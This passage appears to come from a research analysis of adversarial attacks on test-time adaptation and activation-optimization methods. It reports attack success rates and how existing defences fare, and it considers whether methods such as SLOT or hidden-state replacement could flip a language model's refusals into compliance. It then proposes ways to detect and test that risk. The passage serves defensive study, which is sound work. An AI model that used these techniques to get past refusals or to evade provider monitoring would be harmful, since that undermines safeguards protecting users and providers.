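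The attack succeeded around 90% of the time on marked pictures, though the rate varied with the dataset, the adaptation method and the kind of mark. The mix of labels on unmarked pictures stayed close to normal. A provider who watches for a sudden rise in one label would probably miss the attack, and a provider without the correct labels can't measure accuracy directly.

Existing defences gave uneven protection. Ignoring pictures the model was uncertain about didn't help, because the model was even more certain about the malicious pictures than about ordinary ones. A more robust way of computing the batch statistics left the attack's success rate at about 80%. CoTTA's averaging cut it to about 13%, but Nguyen and Nguyen raised it to 41% with a simple change to the malicious pictures. So the finding that realistic attackers do less damage holds for older attacks that try to raise the overall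 error rate, but it gives little reassurance about an attacker who targets only a few pictures.

### How much carries over to activations

An attacker who can write activations directly doesn't need to exploit the model's adaptation to input. In *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025), the attacker replaces a model's hidden states while it processes a harmful request, which requires reading those states and their gradients. An attacker can do this with an open model on their own computer, but not through the standard interfaces to closed models. The paper therefore describes its setting as a compromised or researcher-controlled system, not a protected service accessed remotely.

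A remote user of a service that optimizes activations would normally control only the prompt, and resetting the model after each input would protect other users. In image classifiers, one person's input can also shift the averages applied to another's. Language models usually prevent this by normalizing each token's activations separately.

The 95% and 93% rates from test-time training don't directly apply to activation methods either, because they depend on data that most of these methods don't accept. A developer could create a similar vulnerability by letting users supply examples of good answers and fitting the activations to them. Limited capacity would not prevent the attack, since by Fort's scaling law a few freely chosen activation vectors can determine a long reply.

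The closest parallel is the 17% result for training on the request alone, because SLOT also optimizes the probability of the prompt. SLOT's constant shift in the logits can do much less than a weight update, but it might change the opening words of a refusal when the model is already close to complying. The shift could also make responses safer, as in Saglam and Kalogerias's safety method.

A provider could also adapt the perplexity test to SLOT by adding the fitted vector to the hidden states of the secret questions and checking whether compliant replies become more likely. Because the detector failed on conversations about a single subject, those questions should include some close to the user's own. Feng and colleagues' comparison would test the risk more directly. Researchers would send the same harmful requests to a model with the optimizer on and off, and count how many replies change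 from refusal to compliance.
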